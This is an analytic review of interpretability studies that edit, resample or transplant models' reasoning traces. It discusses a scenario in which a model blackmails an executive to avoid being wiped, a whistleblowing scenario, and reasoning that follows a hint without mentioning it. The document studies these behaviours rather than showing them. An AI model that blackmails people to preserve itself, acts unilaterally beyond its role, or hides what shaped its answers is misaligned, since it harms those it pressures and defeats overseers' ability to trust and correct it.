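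The strict measure can overstate a sentence's effect because it selects continuations by what the model writes later. A trace that never mentions threatening Kyle will rarely end in blackmail, whichever sentence the experimenter removed. Planning sentences could therefore score highly even if removing one of them made no difference by itself. The same selection would tend to raise the score for self-preservation too, so it can't explain why that score is so low. The labels also favoured a higher self-preservation score, since a plan that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation.

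The size of the numbers is harder to interpret. Two sets of 100 continuations with the same 90% rate of blackmail would have a divergence of about 0.01 on average by chance. Values below that probably come from pooled results, or from points where nearly all the continuations end the same way and no sentence can change the outcome much.

Removing a sentence about survival from the reasoning leaves the threat in the prompt, so the model can still read that Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm and may act on this without writing it down. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a role. Changing the emails so that nobody plans to wipe the model would test the motive more directly. Including traces that did not end in blackmail would also help, in case self-preservation matters when the model is undecided.

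### Inserting a doubt

If the text of a trace affects what the model does, inserting a doubt at the right point might prevent the blackmail. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that raised alternatives, consequences, doubts, ethical concerns or questions, or that called for a pause. They wrote the off-policy sentences themselves or took them from other models or other traces by the same model, and they generated the on-policy sentences by resampling at the same point.

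The off-policy insertions barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had larger effects, mostly in the intended direction, and reduced the rates by up to 100% for some targets. This maximum is a poor guide to the typical effect, but the difference between the two kinds of insertion also appeared at randomly chosen positions.

Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion. They recorded whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

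| Scenario and source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail, handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail, same model elsewhere | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Blackmail, resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing, another model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing, handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
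| Whistleblowing, same model elsewhere | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Whistleblowing, resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones. Acknowledgements accounted for most of that difference. They were 10.4 percentage points more common for resampled sentences, while plan shifts were only 2.7 points more common. The small difference in plan shifts seems unlikely to explain the much larger difference in blackmail rates.

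One possible reason is that a plan shift can go in any direction. In one example, after the inserted sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered telling others about his affair instead. This counts as a plan shift but hardly improves the outcome. Plan shifts can also differ in how long they last, and a window of 128 characters covers only the next sentence or two.

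The table also has no row for traces without an insertion. These models often change direction by themselves, with words like "Alternatively" or "Wait". In two examples, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows identical text, but the model ignores it in one and changes its plan in the other. Without a control, we can't tell how many of the 64.7% of plan shifts after handwritten sentences would have happened anyway.

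### Content, wording or fit

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects of off-policy sentences to error correction. An inserted sentence moves the trace away from what the model would write, and the model then ignores or overwrites that sentence as "not me" or "not relevant".

The source of a sentence can't matter in itself, though, because a language model computes its internal state from the text. If someone types the exact sentence that the model would have written, in the same place, the model computes the same state and assigns the same probabilities to every continuation. Any difference in effect between handwritten and resampled sentences must therefore come from their content, their wording, or how well they fit the preceding text. People are different, because they usually have a doubt before they voice it, and deleting the sentence from a transcript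 would not remove the doubt.

Sentences from other traces by the same model match its style, but they were no more effective than handwritten ones, so matching the style is not enough. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar when they inserted text into models' answers to simple questions of taste. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign when asked. Whether the model returned to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the inserted text argued for a different one.

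A model's own words can also fit poorly in their context. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities, which is low when a model is nearly certain what comes next. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own text than on text by any of the others. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. When they strengthened this signal in one of the models, its entropy rose.

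They also took the opening of an answer to "Describe haggis" and placed it after a prompt that asked the model to think of any food. Although the model had written these words itself, its entropy was higher than after the original prompt, as it was for all eight pairs of prompts. This supports the idea that models respond to text that fits the prompt poorly, as well as to text they didn't write. But higher entropy only means that the model is less certain how to continue, so its plan could be either easier or harder to change.

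Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write the insertions. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones. The researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. This distinction is unclear for a single sentence, since its place in the distribution is its probability. The result seems to be better evidence that something other than a sentence's fit with the distribution makes the difference.

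The resampled sentences may work better simply because their content is more specific. Two of the examples of a pause are "Wait, let me think about this more carefully" and "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess". The first is a general appeal for caution that would fit anywhere. The second, which seems to be the resampled one, proposes an alternative to blackmail. "However, that's speculative" is also specific, since it criticises a particular idea in the sentence before it. Handwritten sentences with equally specific content might work as well.

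Results from other tasks also suggest that content matters. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan in 64.7% of cases and resampled ones in 55.1%. The model ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. (On a separate scale from 0 to 5, the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect, 3.84 compared with 3.49.)

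*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes even larger effects in a model that writes out its reasoning before moving a robot. Swapping one named thing for another in the instruction made the robot fail more often. When the researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning for the correct instruction, the robot regained 47.8 percentage points of its success rate. When the instruction was correct, making the same swap in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. In both cases, the inserted reasoning guided the robot's actions even though it contradicted the instruction.

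To separate the three explanations, one could insert different sentences into the same traces and generate 100 continuations from each:

| Inserted sentence | What it changes compared with the first row |
|---|---|
| "However, that's speculative", where the model wrote it | Nothing |
| A paraphrase by another model, in the same place | Wording |
| The original sentence, after a statement of fact | Fit |
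| "Wait, let me think about this more carefully", in the original place | Mainly content |
| No sentence | Baseline |

If the paraphrase works as well as the original, wording doesn't matter much. If the general appeal for caution has little effect even where the model assigns it a high probability, the difference is probably due to content. Fit and content are harder to separate, because the word "that" refers to something else when the sentence is moved. A version that names its target, such as "It's speculative that Jessica has the passcode", would keep its meaning anywhere in the trace.

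*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes seven of these edits, including a paraphrase of the whole chain, a step written by another model, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same.

The appropriate kind of edit also depends on the purpose. If a company wants to know whether inserting a standard warning into every trace would prevent blackmail, the relevant result is the small effect of handwritten sentences. Resampled sentences are better for measuring how much the doubts that the model itself writes affect what it does.

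### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

A model can also follow a hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that ended with the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

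They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of the trace, and had it complete the rest 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The hint could now affect the answers only through the copied sentences.

The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted part grew longer, usually gradually rather than at a single sentence. The model without the hint did not immediately notice an error and turn back. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. (They also found that differences in which sentences appear account for most of the effect of race and gender in a set of hiring prompts.)

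This is good evidence that the transplanted text leads to the hinted answer, but weaker evidence about the hint. All the selected traces ended with that answer, and any trace that argues for an answer makes that answer more likely. By its last sentence, the transplanted text may even state the answer. A better control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If transplanting these has the same effect, the result shows only that reasoning influences answers. The hint would still matter because it makes such reasoning more common.

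*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a post on a personal blog, repeats the experiment by giving the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning to two smaller models. One is a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as the original, and the other is Qwen3-1.7B. In a control, the transplanted reasoning was written without a hint and led to the correct answer. The table shows how often the models gave the answer that the reasoning led to.

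| Model that finishes the reasoning | Transplanted reasoning | Without it | With all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 14 billion parameters | Hinted, wrong | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| Same family, 1.5 billion | Hinted, wrong | 29.6% | 92.5% |
| Same family, 1.5 billion | No hint, correct | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted, wrong | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No hint, correct | 36.4% | 84.1% |

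Correct reasoning had about as strong an effect as hinted reasoning, so the effect in these results is not specific to hints. The control with wrong answers is also feasible, because the original model gave the hinted answer about 30% of the time without a hint (first column), and each of those traces could be transplanted.

Qwen3 followed the text less often when the text contradicted its usual answer. On seven questions, it followed the hinted reasoning about 15% of the time and the correct reasoning about 98% of the time. On six others, it followed the hinted reasoning 97% of the time and the correct reasoning 23% of the time. Qwen3 therefore doesn't seem to detect bias in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that much larger models also tend to return to their usual answer.

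These results come from one blog post, which used questions that the original researchers had selected because the 14-billion-parameter model was easy to influence on them. According to the post, only 38 of the 47 questions in the original problem set were different, and the post's figures leave out the duplicates.

For the two smaller models, all the transplanted text was off-policy, since a larger model had written it, but it still changed most of their answers. The weak effect of a single inserted doubt therefore does not extend to off-policy text in general. A long chain of reasoning gives a model much more to follow than a short sentence, which it can ignore.

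### Keeping the response and changing the prompt

Transplanting measures influence that passes through the written text. The opposite experiment keeps the text the same and changes only the prompt, so any remaining difference can't come from the earlier words of the response. Im, Oldfield and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), using stories in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One prompt contained only the story and the question. The other added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

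The suggestion lowered accuracy, measured against an online community's judgements, from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search with manual checks found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses, though the search may have missed some.

Im and colleagues ran the model on each response once with each prompt and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. This can detect a bias that would not appear in any sampled text. For example, one prompt might make the word "guilt" slightly more likely than "suspicious" at a point where the response contains neither.

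To find out where in the network the difference arises, they trained a small module to edit the model's internal activations. Its task was to make the probabilities under one prompt match those under the other. They measured success by recovery:

recovery = 1 − L/D

D is the average KL divergence between the two prompts before the edit, and L is the divergence after it. If D is 0.10 and L is 0.08, the recovery is 20%. As with generated images, a more realistic edit did not explain the model better. A second module, trained to reproduce the activations themselves, came closer to the real activations but recovered less of the behaviour. For DeepSeek, the recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4%.

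The edits with the largest effects were often at the question, or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response. To check this without the module, Im and colleagues copied the model's own activations at these positions from one prompt to the other. This recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, about 2 to 8 times as much as copying the same number of random positions. Some of the suggestion's influence therefore passes through the network at positions where the text doesn't mention it, and no edit to the visible words would remove that part. But more than 80% of the difference remained, so most of the influence must take other routes.

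The comparison also lacks a control for the extra sentence. As with the hiring model Laya, adding any text could have an effect. A neutral sentence of the same length, such as "I have read the story twice and am curious what you think", would show how much of the difference comes from the opinion. Im and colleagues studied only one suggestion and one kind of question, so it is unclear whether spaces and line breaks play the same role in other tasks.
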